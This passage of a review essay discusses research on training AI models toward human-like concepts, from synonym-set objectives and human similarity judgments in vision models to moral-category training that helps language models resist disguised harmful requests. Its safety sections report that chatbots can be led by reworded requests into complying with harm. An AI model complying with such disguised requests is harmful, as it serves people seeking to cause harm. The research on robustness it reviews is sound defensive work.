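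Iyer and colleagues also measured *perplexity*, a standard score for how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. On the mixed text, the models trained on copies of sentences with broader terms from the chatbot had a perplexity of 56, compared with 63 for the matching baseline. But the averaged loss raised perplexity to between 228 and 244 with broader terms, and to about 2,700 with synonyms, where the baseline had 123.

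Weighting common and rare words equally should somewhat harm next-token prediction, but this can't be the whole explanation. When a model trains on *n* copies of a sentence, each with a different correct noun, the total loss on the noun is *n* times the averaged loss. The two methods should therefore have had similar effects, so something else about the procedures must have differed.

The paper's evidence that concept training helps models handle unfamiliar kinds of text has a different flaw. The paper divides a model's perplexity on an unfamiliar kind of text by the perplexity of a model trained on that kind. It calculates perplexity on exact tokens for the baselines but on the set of acceptable words for the concept-trained models. The ratios therefore aren't comparable, and a lower one doesn't show greater robustness.

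Some of the acceptable words are not synonyms. Iyer and colleagues list "pie" and "cookie" as synonyms of "cake", so a model would minimize the averaged loss by making "pie" as likely as "cake" after "birthday". They also compare how models continue the sentence "This word has appeared in 53". The baseline's top five answers are all forms of "articles", while the concept-trained models' answers also include "searches", "episodes" and "cases". The researchers see this as a sign of broader conceptual understanding. But appearing in 53 articles is different from appearing in 53 episodes, and a model that treats the two as interchangeable has lost a distinction that people make.

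### A larger experiment with better controls

Zhang and colleagues' experiment is more convincing. They trained nine base models from the Llama, Qwen and Falcon families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on 8,000 short passages of web text each (at most about two million tokens). They repeated the training with three random seeds and used two collections of text.

The method finds synonyms without a dictionary. For each noun, verb or adjective that is a single token, it took the model's 100 most probable tokens at that position and chose synonyms from among them. One version kept up to ten candidates with the same part of speech and an embedding close to the original word's (a cosine of at least 0.75). The other prompted the model's chatbot version to pick the candidates that would preserve the meaning. For "placed" in "this sticker can be placed here", the set might include "positioned",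 "attached" and "put". The method applied to about 24% of all tokens.

The main test used nine collections of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity of meaning. Zhang and colleagues averaged each model's last-layer representations over each sentence, took the cosine between the two averages in each pair, and correlated the results with the human ratings. Concept training at *λ* = 1 beat ordinary next-token training on the same text in all 36 comparisons (nine models, two text collections and two ways of choosing synonyms). Most gains were between 0.5 and 2.5 points on a scale where a perfect correlation is 100.

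The table shows the models with the smallest and largest gains on one text collection, and a more typical model, all with synonyms chosen by embedding. The last two columns give scores after contrastive fine-tuning, a standard way to produce good sentence embeddings. It moves a sentence's embedding towards that of a sentence that follows from it and away from that of one that contradicts it.

| Model | Next-token training | Concept training | Random synonyms | Concept, then contrastive | Random, then contrastive |
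|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.5 | 52.9 | 44.2 | 82.4 | 82.0 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 49.0 | 50.4 | 41.7 | 80.2 | 80.3 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 44.2 | 48.5 | 18.9 | 79.8 | 79.9 |

Zhang and colleagues replaced each set of synonyms with random, unrelated words to test whether any set of alternatives would help, perhaps by keeping the model from memorising exact words. The scores fell, most steeply when those words had the greatest weight. Concept training also did better than training on copies of the text with synonyms swapped in, a method similar to the sentence copying of Iyer and colleagues. Another control kept next-token prediction but gave nouns, verbs and adjectives five times the weight of other tokens. The resulting models predicted such words better than the concept-trained ones, but their similarity scores matched human judgements less closely. The gains therefore depend on which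 words are in the synonym sets, and don't come merely from giving meaningful words more weight.

However, contrastive fine-tuning raised the scores by about 20 to 60 points and erased the differences between the models, including those trained on random synonyms. Concept training before this step would therefore do almost nothing to improve how well sentence embeddings match human ratings. The result also suggests that the models already had most of the relevant information, and that concept training made a little more of it readable in the last layer. Earlier comparisons of embeddings found that the last layer is often a poor source of information about meaning, and Zhang and colleagues suggest this as a reason why their larger models often agreed less well with people than smaller ones. Repeating the test on middle layers would show whether concept training changes what a model represents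 or only where the information is easiest to read.

Applying the summed loss to one word in each passage worked about as well as applying it to every eligible word, and training on a quarter of the passages worked about as well as training on all of them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a little concept training has a large effect. But if the model were learning which words share a meaning, one concept at a time, more examples should have helped. This result, too, fits better with a general adjustment to how the model encodes sentences.

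Beyond similarity ratings, the concept-trained models improved on 15 short tasks that use embeddings, such as sorting questions by topic or finding duplicates. They also did slightly better on three tests of science and factual knowledge, but no better on three tests of common sense about physical and everyday situations. Zhang and colleagues suggest that factual questions depend more on the meanings of individual words, and common sense on expectations that synonyms don't capture. If so, concept training probably won't give a model much of the unstated knowledge it needs to handle unfamiliar cases as people would.

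Concept training also left the models slightly worse at predicting text overall than ordinary training on the same text. Their perplexity over all tokens was one or two points higher, about the same as before any extra training. On nouns, verbs and adjectives, their perplexity was lower than after ordinary training, which is surprising because ordinary training directly rewards predicting the exact word. The models went through the same small collection of text five times, so ordinary training may have made them memorise particular words, and the synonyms may have reduced this.

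### Other units that researchers call concepts

Other training methods also claim to teach concepts, but they use the word for quite different things.

*Improving Large Language Models with Concept-Aware Fine-Tuning* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses "concept" to mean a phrase or expression that spans several tokens. Llama 3 splits "ribonucleic acid" into five tokens and normally learns to predict them one at a time. Chen and colleagues add four output layers so that the model learns to predict the next five tokens together, and discard these layers after fine-tuning. On a test of Python programming, this raised the accuracy of a fully fine-tuned Llama 3 8B from 40.5% to 49.3%. On a mathematics test, the gain was smaller, from 23.7% to 25.2%. The method also improved summaries of hospital notes and the design of molecules and proteins.

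To check whether concepts explained the gain, they counted multi-token expressions, such as the contents of brackets, in the programming problems. The improvement was 11.7 percentage points on problems with more such expressions than average and 7.6 points on the rest. This fits their explanation, but problems with more of these expressions may simply be longer. The method still rewards only the exact sequence in the text, so a model gets no credit for predicting "mom" when the text says "mother".

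*Large Concept Models* (Barrault, Duquenne and colleagues, 2024) describes a model from Meta that predicts the embedding of the next sentence rather than the next token, and calls each sentence's embedding a concept. The embeddings are meant to be independent of language, so a sentence and its translation should count as the same concept. A sentence usually combines several concepts in the psychologist's sense, though. Someone who understands "the cat chased the mouse" can use the concept of a cat in other sentences, but learning to predict whole sentences doesn't guarantee that a model can do the same.

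*LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts* (Tack, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) introduces CoCoMix, a method that takes its concepts from inside another model. The researchers run a sparse autoencoder on a small version of GPT-2 and select the features that most affect GPT-2's prediction of the next token. A new model then learns to predict those features as well as the token. It compresses its predicted features into a vector and inserts the vector among its own representations, so the features can influence what it writes.

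A CoCoMix model with 1.38 billion parameters matched an ordinary one after 21.5% fewer training tokens. The reduction in computation is smaller, because the inserted vectors increase the computation needed for each token. In a shorter comparison, average accuracy on five reasoning tests rose from 48.7% to 49.7%. Learning directly from the small model's predictions, without features, gave 49.1%. Tack and colleagues did not test whether the features match human concepts, and there is reason to doubt that they do, because such features depend on the autoencoder's random seed. *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (2026) moves further from human concepts by having the model learn its own codes for groups of tokens. In one comparison, adding layers that work on these codes improved average scores by 0.2 to 0.8 points.

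### Designing concepts into a model

Shani, who co-wrote both papers on synonym sets, argues that researchers should build concepts into language models instead of searching for them after training. One of Shani's reasons is that the features sparse autoencoders find are unstable.

*From Found to Designed* sorts the options by where the concepts come from and when they enter the model. Concepts can come from the model's own representations or from something people have made, such as a dictionary or a database of facts. They can enter through the training objective, through the model's architecture, while the model is generating an answer, or afterwards, when someone interprets what it has done. CoCoMix, for example, takes its concepts from a model and introduces them through the training objective. Shani finds that researchers have done comparatively little with concepts during generation,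 and that groups working on different stages often pursue the same idea under different names.

The categories on this map sometimes overlap. Shani lists the work of Iyer and colleagues under concepts that come from a model, but half of their methods use WordNet, which people compiled. Where the concepts come from still matters in practice. A list made by people is easier to inspect and may fit human concepts better, but it can impose distinctions that suit the subject poorly. A model's own groupings are more flexible but may differ from how people think.

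Changing the training objective takes relatively little work, but it leaves the inside of the model as hard to interpret as before. Building concepts into the architecture takes more work, but it lets people inspect and edit those concepts. For example, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes Steerling-8B, whose developers made interpretability part of its training and can trace its output to concepts that people understand.

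Shani acknowledges that explicit concepts are not necessarily useful. People combine concepts using reusable rules, so they can understand a phrase such as "a striped piano" the first time they hear it. A model might have a separate unit for every concept and still combine them only through memorised associations. No current design solves this. There is also no agreed way to tell a concept that a model uses from a feature that merely goes along with one, and no common test for comparing the approaches. Someone also has to decide whose concepts to build in. If the designers fix them too early, the model may miss distinctions it would otherwise have learned from experience.

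The direct evidence for the proposal is also weaker than *From Found to Designed* implies. The paper cites the two experiments with synonym sets as showing gains in robustness and in agreement with people. Zhang and colleagues found a small, consistent improvement in agreement with people, but the results of Iyer and colleagues don't establish a gain in robustness.

### Whether a set of synonyms is a concept

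Concepts let people sort, generalise and communicate, and a set of synonyms helps most with communicating. A model can learn that "mom" and "mother" mean the same thing without learning who counts as a mother, which matters in hard cases such as surrogacy or adoption. Similarly, a model could learn every synonym of "bird" and still count bats as birds and exclude penguins.

Synonym sets also can't represent typicality, because a word is either acceptable or not. If the list for Rosch's sentence about birds on telephone wires included both "sparrows" and "turkeys", the averaged loss would push their probabilities closer together and remove some of the evidence of typicality that next-token prediction provides. The summed loss would remove less of that evidence, but it wouldn't teach the model which word is more typical either. A better objective might weight each word by how well people think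 it fits.

Another difficulty is that Zhang and colleagues build a new set of synonyms for each sentence. "Placed" has one set in a sentence about stickers and should have another in a sentence about a race. This makes sense because the word means different things in the two sentences, but each set then describes only one use of a word, not something that stays the same from one sentence to the next. Nothing in the training links the sets for different sentences about the same thing.

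The source of the synonyms also limits what a model can learn about human concepts. When a model supplies its own synonyms, it learns to act more consistently on similarities it already represents, including mistaken ones. Words with opposite meanings, such as "hot" and "cold", often appear in the same contexts and can have similar embeddings, so a cosine threshold may accept some of them as synonyms. Zhang and colleagues had people check a sample of the synonym sets, but those people did not choose the words.

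Neither experiment tested whether concept training brings a model's category boundaries or typicality ratings closer to people's. Zhang and colleagues used similarity ratings for whole sentences, and a model can do well on these by recognising paraphrases. Comparing a model's typicality ratings with Rosch's before and after concept training would be a more direct test. Improvement would be more impressive than if the model had been trained on human ratings, which supply people's judgments directly, because synonym sets contain no information about typicality.

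## Training model representations to fit human judgments

Researchers can also train a model's internal representations directly on people's judgments of similarity or typicality. The loss falls as the distances between representations come to match the similarities people see. Behavioural training may use the same human judgments, but its loss depends only on the model's answers, and a model can often get those right without changing its representations much.

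Suppose a model represents "comforting a friend" as (10, 1) and "mocking a friend" as (10, −1), where the first number encodes the setting and the second encodes whether the action is kind. Their cosine similarity is 0.98 because the setting dominates. Behavioural training could teach the model to call one action good and the other bad without changing these representations, by giving the second number a weight of 5 in its answer and the first number no weight. The model would then be over 99% confident in both answers. But its answer for "mocking a friend" would reverse if an unusual wording added 2 to the second number, which is a small change in this space. Training with a loss on the distances between representations would push the two actions apart, perhaps to (10, 5) and (10, −5), and the same change in wording would no longer reverse the answer. Behavioural training can also change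 representations, but it can reach a low loss without doing so.

### From human choices to ten million labelled triplets

This approach is most developed in vision. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) found that vision models represent the similarities among dog breeds quite well, but are much less systematic about broader relations, such as dogs and fish both being animals. In one standard model, lizards are close to some plants and fruits because the pictures have similar textures, colours or backgrounds.

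Collecting human judgments on enough pictures to retrain a large model would be very expensive. The researchers therefore used existing judgments on a small set of pictures to build a teacher model, then used it to label many more pictures.

The teacher was a version of SigLIP, a model that had learned from millions of pictures paired with text. The human data were 4.7 million odd-one-out choices that 12,340 people had made about the 1,854 objects in THINGS. The researchers left SigLIP itself unchanged and fitted a map

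*x*′ = *Wx* + *b*

from its representations to a new space in which similarities predict people's choices. *W* has about 1.3 million adjustable values, so the fitting included a penalty that kept the map close to a uniform scaling. This helped to preserve which pictures were near each other in SigLIP's original space.

Because people disagree about many triplets, the researchers fitted the map to the probability that people would choose each of the three possible pairs as the most similar, rather than to a single right answer. They estimated these probabilities with a statistical model of the human choices. The teacher's odd-one-out accuracy rose from 44.2% to 61.7%, against a human ceiling of 66.7%. This took it from about a third of the way between chance and the ceiling to 85% of the way.

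The researchers then ran the teacher on the 1.28 million photographs in ImageNet and sorted its representations into 500 clusters. They drew 10 million triplets of photographs, each with two from one cluster and one from another, and recorded the probability the teacher assigned to each of the three possible pairs. More triplets brought no further improvement.

Finally, they trained student models on these labels. The procedure turns the similarities among a student's three representations into probabilities, by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. The loss for a triplet is

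loss = Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*),

where *p* is the teacher's probability that a given pair is the most similar, *q* is the student's, and the sum runs over the three pairs.

Suppose the pictures show a lizard, a dog and a fern. The teacher gives the lizard and the dog a similarity of 2 and the other pairs 0, so its probabilities are 0.79 for lizard–dog and 0.11 for each of the others. A student that relies on texture gives the 2 to the lizard and the fern instead, and its loss is 1.36. It would be 0 if the student's probabilities matched the teacher's. The loss uses no category labels, and adding the same amount to all three similarities doesn't change it, so the student learns only how the pictures relate to one another.

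The training also rescaled the student's similarities and penalised moving its parameters far from their starting values. Without the penalty, the student could lose useful distinctions it had already learned. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, the map that best matched human judgments did slightly worse on other tasks than one that also preserved local similarities.

### Effects on agreement with people

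To test the students, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected new odd-one-out choices from 473 people, using three kinds of triplet. The table shows the range of scores across students before and after training. The last column shows how often one person's choice matched the majority choice of four other people.

| Pictures in the triplet | Students before | Students after | One person with others |
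|---|---|---|---|
| From three different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| All from one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The trained students score above the last column in two rows. That column isn't the highest possible score because the students' scores measure agreement with the majority.

Training helped most with broad distinctions. For distinctions within categories, the weakest student models improved considerably, but no student model scored above 63% after training. DINOv1, which had learned from unlabeled images, has a published score of 62.9% both before and after training.

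Training also brought the students' uncertainty closer to people's. People take longer over triplets they are unsure about, so the researchers correlated response times with how evenly each student divided its probability among the three pairs. For pictures from three different categories, the correlation was between −0.01 and 0.18 before training and between 0.48 and 0.51 afterwards. A system that can identify the cases people find hard could ask for help with them.

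Agreement also improved on similarity data that other teams had collected with different methods. One rank correlation rose more than fourteenfold, partly because it started so low. The starting value must have been below about 0.07, since correlations can't exceed 1.

Muttenthaler and colleagues suggest that the method might also help language models, since next-token prediction mostly teaches a model to distinguish between likely words and teaches it little about how they relate to unlikely ones. On the new triplets, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Pro, which process both text and pictures, did only about as well as, or slightly better than, the better vision models did before they were trained with the method. But in tests with words, language models recover broad categories fairly well and have more trouble with the structure inside them, so a method that mainly repairs broad structure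 may help them less than it helps vision models.

### Effects on few-shot learning and robustness

The researchers next tested whether the new representations were more useful for other tasks. They compared simple classifiers trained on each student's representations from before and after the training on human similarities.

In the hardest test, where the classifier had one labelled example of each class, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 comparisons across ten image datasets. In the best case, the model DINOv2 became 2.7 times as accurate at classifying pets.

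In BREEDS, another set of tests, a classifier learns from some kinds of an object and is tested on others. For example, it might learn what a dog is from some breeds and then have to recognise different ones. All the students improved on all four BREEDS tests. They also improved by up to 9.5 percentage points on photographs chosen because models tend to misclassify them. These gains were comparable to those of methods designed for robustness. The accuracy of CapPa, a model trained to write captions, rose by a factor of 1.6 on these photographs. If CapPa also had the 9.5-point gain, its accuracy rose from about 16% to about 25%, so it still misclassified most of them.

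This is better evidence for the value of human-like representations than correlations across existing models, because the researchers changed the representations and measured the effect. The effect was also in the direction that the theory of learning from shared similarities predicts. However, the teacher had seen far more varied data than some of its students. The ImageNet classifier gained the most on BREEDS, and it might have gained from copying SigLIP's similarities even if the researchers had not fitted SigLIP to human choices.

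Muttenthaler and colleagues compared an aligned student with a baseline model without the human alignment. They showed people triplets on which the two models disagreed, and every participant agreed more often with the aligned student. The baseline relied more on superficial features of style, so the human data affected which similarities the student learned. But the main robustness results compare each student with itself before training, so they combine the effects of the human data and a strong teacher.

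### Moral categories in language models

*Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (Li, Teng and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to moral concepts. A chatbot may refuse a harmful request in its usual form but comply when somebody disguises it, though a person would easily recognise the intent. Li and colleagues explain this human ability with prototype theory. If people judge new cases by how typical they are of a moral category, strange wording matters little as long as the action resembles the central cases.

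They first tested whether the representations of 23 language models separate opposed moral categories, as people separate cruelty from kindness, and preserve typicality within each category. For example, beating a stranger is presumably a more typical case of cruelty than making a sarcastic remark. The models often failed at both. Larger models and models at different stages of alignment training had the same problems, which suggests that neither greater size nor more of the usual training will solve them.

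Li and colleagues then developed *representational similarity optimisation*, which trains a model's internal representations to match the categories expressed in people's moral judgments and applies no training signal to the model's written responses. They compared it with standard behavioural training, using the same 251,334 human moral annotations for both.

| Training | Explicit moral judgments | Structure of moral categories | Resistance to disguised requests |
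|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | Learned as intended | Largely unchanged | Worse |
| Representational | Smaller gains | Reorganised | Better |

Resistance improved across models of different sizes, several benchmarks and several kinds of attack. Both methods used the same annotations, so better data can't explain the difference. The method that did better on moral judgments did worse at resisting attacks, which suggests that asking a model for moral judgments is a poor way to predict its resistance.

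In an earlier paper, three of the same researchers (Li, Teng and Wang, 2026) used a sparse autoencoder to isolate moral features in Qwen3-8B, then changed the relations among those features to fit human data. The altered model won 75% of paired comparisons on Flames, a benchmark of adversarial questions. Training the representations directly is probably sounder, since the features a sparse autoencoder finds depend partly on its random seed.

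The human data in the earlier paper came from Social-Chemistry-101, a collection of crowd-sourced rules of thumb about everyday behaviour. It supplied about 251,000 items, so the later paper very likely uses the same source. If so, training models to fit judgments about matters such as manners and friendship made them more resistant to requests for serious harm. That would be a striking example of the generalisation that human-like concepts are supposed to make possible.

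### Why answers can change while categories stay the same

*Decoded but Unused*, by Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz, also supports the idea that behavioural training can change how a model uses a representation more than it changes the representation itself. The paper examines why describing the same event differently changes a model's moral verdict. A probe could already detect the framing in the base model, which had only learned to predict text, but the framing had no causal effect on that model's judgment. It did have an effect in the instruction-tuned version, where the direction that encoded the framing matched the direction that determined the judgment 8.4 times as closely as in the base model.

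This may also help explain why behavioural training made models easier to attack. If training connects a model's judgments to the way a request is framed, someone who controls the framing gains more influence over the judgment. But Li and colleagues' result could have a simpler cause, because standard fine-tuning may weaken a model's defences whatever it teaches. *Objective Matters* (2026) compared several fine-tuning objectives and found that vulnerability to attacks rose as training went on. The objectives differed little at 25,000 to 50,000 tokens of training, but by 200,000 to 400,000 tokens vulnerability had risen most steeply under the two standard methods, which train a model to imitate example answers or to prefer better answers over worse ones. Giving a model the same amount of behavioural training on non-moral judgments would show how much of the increase in vulnerability has to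 do with moral categories.

Behavioural training can also change representations. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* reports that rewarding models for the quality of their moral reasoning made them several times more robust to attacks, while random rewards brought no improvement. The training also changed the models' representations noticeably. On a measure where 1 means that two sets of representations have the same structure, the trained models scored 0.82 to 0.83 against the originals, compared with 0.98 after training on noise.

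These rewards depended on what the models wrote, so models can become robust without a loss on internal distances. What a model needs to represent to do well in training may matter more than where the loss applies. A model can learn verdicts on a fixed list of actions by finding any feature that separates the good ones from the bad, but good moral reasoning probably requires more of the underlying structure. But the training also lowered a 27-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a standard test of moral judgment by about 11 percentage points. In this experiment, as in the one by Li and colleagues, the models that resisted attacks best were not the best at explicit moral judgments.

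### Whether human likeness does the work

Li and colleagues interpret their results as support for the view that organising concepts around prototypes helps people, and now models, adapt to new situations. Their comparison isn't enough to establish this. One method applies the loss to answers and the other to representations, but both use human judgments, so the experiment can't show whether a loss on representations with a different target would have worked as well. Even if graded human categories do help, that wouldn't favour prototypes over stored examples, because both theories predict that some members of a category are more typical than others.

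Representational losses can improve safety without any human similarity data. Models are often less safe in some languages than in others. *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually* (2026) trained a model's representations to point in the same direction across languages, which raised safety in every language to a level comparable with that of a reference language such as English. The loss targeted consistency between languages and did not require the model to group actions as people do.

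*BIRD* describes a method for giving a student model a desired behaviour of a teacher model by copying the structure of the teacher's representations. In image classification, it improved accuracy under difficult conditions by up to 18% over the next best method, even when the teacher was 25 times smaller than the student and had been trained on much simpler data. Across more than 400 teacher-student pairs, three measurable properties of the teacher's representations explained up to 85% of the variation in how well the transfer worked. The method also improved the safety of language models when combined with a standard form of behavioural training. A teacher's usefulness may therefore depend on the general structure of its representations, and fitting them to human judgments may be only one way to produce a good structure.

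Models can also be trained to match brain recordings. *Monkey upload* describes training a vision model to match recordings from the visual system of macaques. Earlier studies had mostly matched a network's first layers to V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and many reported greater robustness to attacks and corrupted images. But V1 responds to simple features such as edges and bars, so matching it can't make a network more robust by giving it human-like concepts of dogs or chairs.

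These losses may all work by making representations depend less on surface details, such as the language of a request or the texture of a picture. If so, human judgments are one useful source of information about which details to ignore. They may still be the best source for a concept such as cruelty, because there is no obvious other way for a model to learn what counts as cruel in an unfamiliar case.

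Two controls would help settle the question for Li and colleagues' method. One would keep the loss but shuffle the human annotations among the actions, so that training changed the representations without teaching the model human categories. The other would replace the human categories with equally coherent ones unrelated to morality, such as whether an action takes place at home or at work. If only the human categories improved resistance to attacks, that would be strong evidence that they were responsible for the improvement.

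### Larger models and side effects

Most of the vision student models are small by current standards, and all of them, including DINOv2, only turn pictures into representations. The strongest chatbots are far larger and go through much longer behavioural training, and only the companies that own them could try the method on them. Independent researchers could replicate the results on open models. This would be valuable because both papers on moral categories come from overlapping teams and the matched comparison dates only from September 2026.

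If a company trained a model's moral categories early on, later behavioural training might undo the work. Li and colleagues' results give some reason for optimism, because behavioural training left the structure of moral categories largely unchanged in their experiments. But the models they tested had poor categories to begin with, so we don't know whether a better structure would survive. We also don't know whether the model would stay resistant to attacks if standard fine-tuning weakens defences in general.

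Tests of capability also need to extend well beyond moral questions. The vision students mostly improved on other tasks, but they did not in 8 of the 40 one-shot comparisons, and their training included a penalty to protect what they had already learned. A language model also uses its representations of actions such as deceiving or attacking for legitimate purposes, such as writing fiction and explaining history. Moving those representations could affect this work even if the model's answers to moral questions hardly change.

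Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained on human judgments may copy the flaws in those judgments. Such flaws may be hard to notice in moral categories, since training a model's representations had only modest effects on its explicit judgments. If the annotators shared a prejudice, the model's categories could reflect it while its answers to direct questions showed little sign of it.

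## Arguments that similarity scores cannot settle the matter

Better controls could show whether human judgments, rather than some other part of the training, made a model safer. But they would not satisfy critics who doubt that any similarity score can show that a model shares human concepts. These critics question what a score means, so more scores of the same kind would not answer their objections.

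### Different mechanisms can give the same answers

Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, reconstruct an argument that they find throughout research comparing neural networks with brains:

- If a model correlates with people's behaviour or brain activity, it does what people do.
- This model correlates with people's behaviour or brain activity.
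- Therefore, this model does what people do.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the first premise is false. Image classifiers that agree well with people about ordinary photographs can still label a panda a gibbon after changes to the picture that nobody can see. According to Guest and Martin, researchers who see such a failure usually conclude that the model needs adjusting, and keep relying on the premise when their results are favourable.

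A model that does what people do will probably correlate with human data, but a correlation doesn't establish that the model does what people do. Inferring that it does is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. The match could come from a different mechanism, just as two sorting programs can return the same list using different algorithms.

Scientists seldom prove things by deduction, though, and Guest and Martin say they don't recommend applying deductive rules to inductive problems. A correlation can still be evidence. Its strength depends on how likely other mechanisms were to produce it:

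odds after = odds before × *P*(match | same mechanism) / *P*(match | different mechanism).

Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a model sorts animals as people do or in some other way. If the human mechanism would produce a high correlation 95% of the time and the alternatives 80% of the time, a high correlation raises the probability of the human mechanism only from 50% to 54%. Adding more ordinary animals changes little, because the alternatives would usually produce a high correlation on those too. Passing a test that the alternatives would pass only 10% of the time would raise the probability to 90%.

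Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, recommend building studies around cases where rival explanations predict different results. They also recommend comparing several models, including simple statistical ones, and disabling or changing parts of a model to see whether it still matches people.

Suppose a model counts anything small that flies as a bird. Researchers could discover this by testing it on penguins and bats, or by intervening on its representations. If they removed the information about flight from its representation of a robin, and it stopped classifying the robin as a bird, they would know that it had relied on flight. People presumably don't, since most would say that a robin that has lost its wings is still a bird.

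However, researchers can uncover a model's mechanism by intervening on it, while psychologists don't fully know the mechanism in people and can't switch off a single concept in someone's head. Finding particular differences between models and people is therefore easier than showing that both work the same way. Shah and colleagues add that a good match can disappear when researchers choose another way of linking a model's output to human behaviour. For example, chatbots rate words for emotion much as people do but seldom mention emotion unprompted.

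How much a model's mechanism matters depends on what the model is for. *A Metatheory of Classical and Modern Connectionism* (Guest and Martin, 2025) contrasts researchers who build neural networks to explore what a theory of the mind implies with those who mainly want accurate predictions. A model meant to explain human thought must have the right mechanism. If the aim is reliability, the model can use any mechanism as long as it treats new cases as people would, though knowing the mechanism still helps to predict what the model will do in untested cases.

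### Whether the concepts inside a model are real

Some critics doubt that the "concepts" researchers find and change inside models are more than statistical summaries. Weatherby, Shoemaker and Recht make this case in *Reify This* (The Ideas Letter, 2026), mainly by comparison with intelligence testing. To *reify* an abstraction is to treat it as a thing. In the early twentieth century, Charles Spearman and Cyril Burt used factor analysis, which condenses many correlated measurements into a few numbers, to extract a single factor from test scores. They called it *g* and believed it caused the scores. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould objected that factor analysis will extract a factor from any set of variables. Weatherby and colleagues give the example of data on oak trees, boat speeds, cat whiskers and film reviews.

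Weatherby and colleagues consider the sparse autoencoder a modern form of factor analysis. Anthropic's researchers used one to find a feature that was active when Claude processed pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, its name, or translations of the name into Chinese and Tagalog. When they fixed the feature's value and asked Claude what it was, Claude said it was the bridge. Weatherby and colleagues call this a success cherry-picked from some 10 million features. Claude had also written the features' labels, and later experiments by other researchers found that some labels were plainly wrong. For example, the text "Homer takes us on an epic journey" received the label "numeric values and related words".

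Gould's point applies to autoencoders. They produce features from any model's activations, even those of an untrained model with random parameters, and many of the features change with the random seed. Finding features is therefore not evidence that the model has concepts. Showing that a feature predicts something isn't enough either, since *g* also predicts how people will do on tests they haven't taken.

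But researchers can change a feature and observe the effect, whereas nobody can directly raise a person's *g* to see which scores go up. When Sofroniew and colleagues added emotion vectors to Claude's activations, its choices changed in close agreement with what the vectors' ordinary activity suggested. In Google DeepMind's *Activation Steering with SAEs*, Conmy and Nanda found a single autoencoder feature that steered GPT-2 XL towards anger better than a vector from earlier work. Their results for weddings were more mixed, and the autoencoder's reconstruction of a wedding vector worked slightly worse than the original.

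Such experiments show that a direction has effects, but not that its label is right. A feature labelled "anger" might represent rudeness instead, and adding it would still make text seem angrier. To test the label, researchers have to use it to make predictions, for example that the feature will respond to quiet resentment but not to friendly teasing.

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) compares an autoencoder's features with features computed from knowledge of the concepts relevant to a task, because nobody knows the true features of a realistic model. Since this standard is based on human concepts, an autoencoder that correctly found different concepts in the model could score badly.

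### Human-like attributes in a video game

People can read too much into even a well-measured effect. In *If LLMs Have Human-Like Attributes, Then So Does Age of Empires II*, de Wynter (2026) built a very simple neural network inside a strategy game and trained it to compute AND, the logical function that gives 1 only when both inputs are 1. De Wynter also proved that the game can in principle carry out any computation, so a large enough version could run a language model. It would give the same answers, but people would probably find them less human if they came extremely slowly from a simulated medieval battlefield. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) lists natural language, an emotional tone and a pair of eyes among the superficial features that lead people to see human qualities in AI.

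De Wynter argues that experiments cannot settle whether language models have human-like attributes in general, not that models lack them. If researchers assume that a model understands language and their experiment supports this, the argument is circular. If the experiment fails, they can't tell whether the assumption or the experiment was at fault. De Wynter instead proposes a "null" assumption, under which researchers would measure specific behaviours by explicit criteria without treating the results as evidence for or against an attribute such as understanding.

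One objection is that a program keeps its properties whatever machine runs it. A reader commenting on Language Log's *Annals of Anthropomorphism* (2026) argues that if Claude is conscious in a data centre, it is also conscious on a slower system. On this view, the game shows only that people's impressions are unreliable. Similarity scores are less vulnerable than impressions, because a model running inside the game would have the same embeddings and so the same correlation with human ratings.

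The charge of circularity also seems too broad. Researchers can test whether a model's similarities match people's without assuming that they do, and many models have done badly on such tests. De Wynter's point about failed experiments is stronger. Some small models, for example, fail similarity questions even though their embeddings contain much of the information needed to answer them.

A researcher following the null assumption would report that a model's similarity scores for 50 birds correlate with people's at, say, 0.6, against a ceiling of 0.9, and not that the model "understands birds". *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) offers a checklist with a similar aim, under which researchers define the behaviour in measurable terms, state whether their evidence is behavioural, functional or causal, and write down two to five other explanations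 for the result.

Unlike de Wynter's proposal, the checklist allows researchers to call something a concept once it has passed a stated test. Avoiding all such interpretation would have a drawback, because people want to predict what a model will do outside the experiment, and that requires some hypothesis about what produced its answers.

### Concepts for which people have no words

Similarity tests usually start from items that people have chosen, so they can miss distinctions that only the model makes. An encoding model can even discard such distinctions, since it needs only a few of the language model's dimensions to predict brain activity. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, assume that machines have concepts people lack. They also think familiar words can't be applied to machine concepts that resemble ours without misleading people.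 In 2017, OpenAI reported a "sentiment neuron", whose activity correlated with how positive or negative a text was. Hewitt and colleagues would give whatever it detects a new name, as a reminder that it probably differs from what people mean by sentiment.

Schut and colleagues (2023) extracted unfamiliar concepts from AlphaZero, a chess program that plays better than any person, and taught them to four top grandmasters. People can therefore learn at least some machine concepts that are new to them.

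Hewitt and colleagues propose adding new words to a language model's vocabulary. Training adjusts only each new word's embedding, using pairs of preferred and rejected responses to prompts that contain the word. People can then use the word in ordinary sentences, and the model behaves exactly as before when the word is absent. The researchers tested three such words on Google's Gemma.

One new word meant ensuring that a response had the requested length. When the researchers tested plain-English instructions asking for 400 to 600 or 600 to 1,000 words, Gemma never complied. It complied much more often when they replaced "ensure" with the new word.

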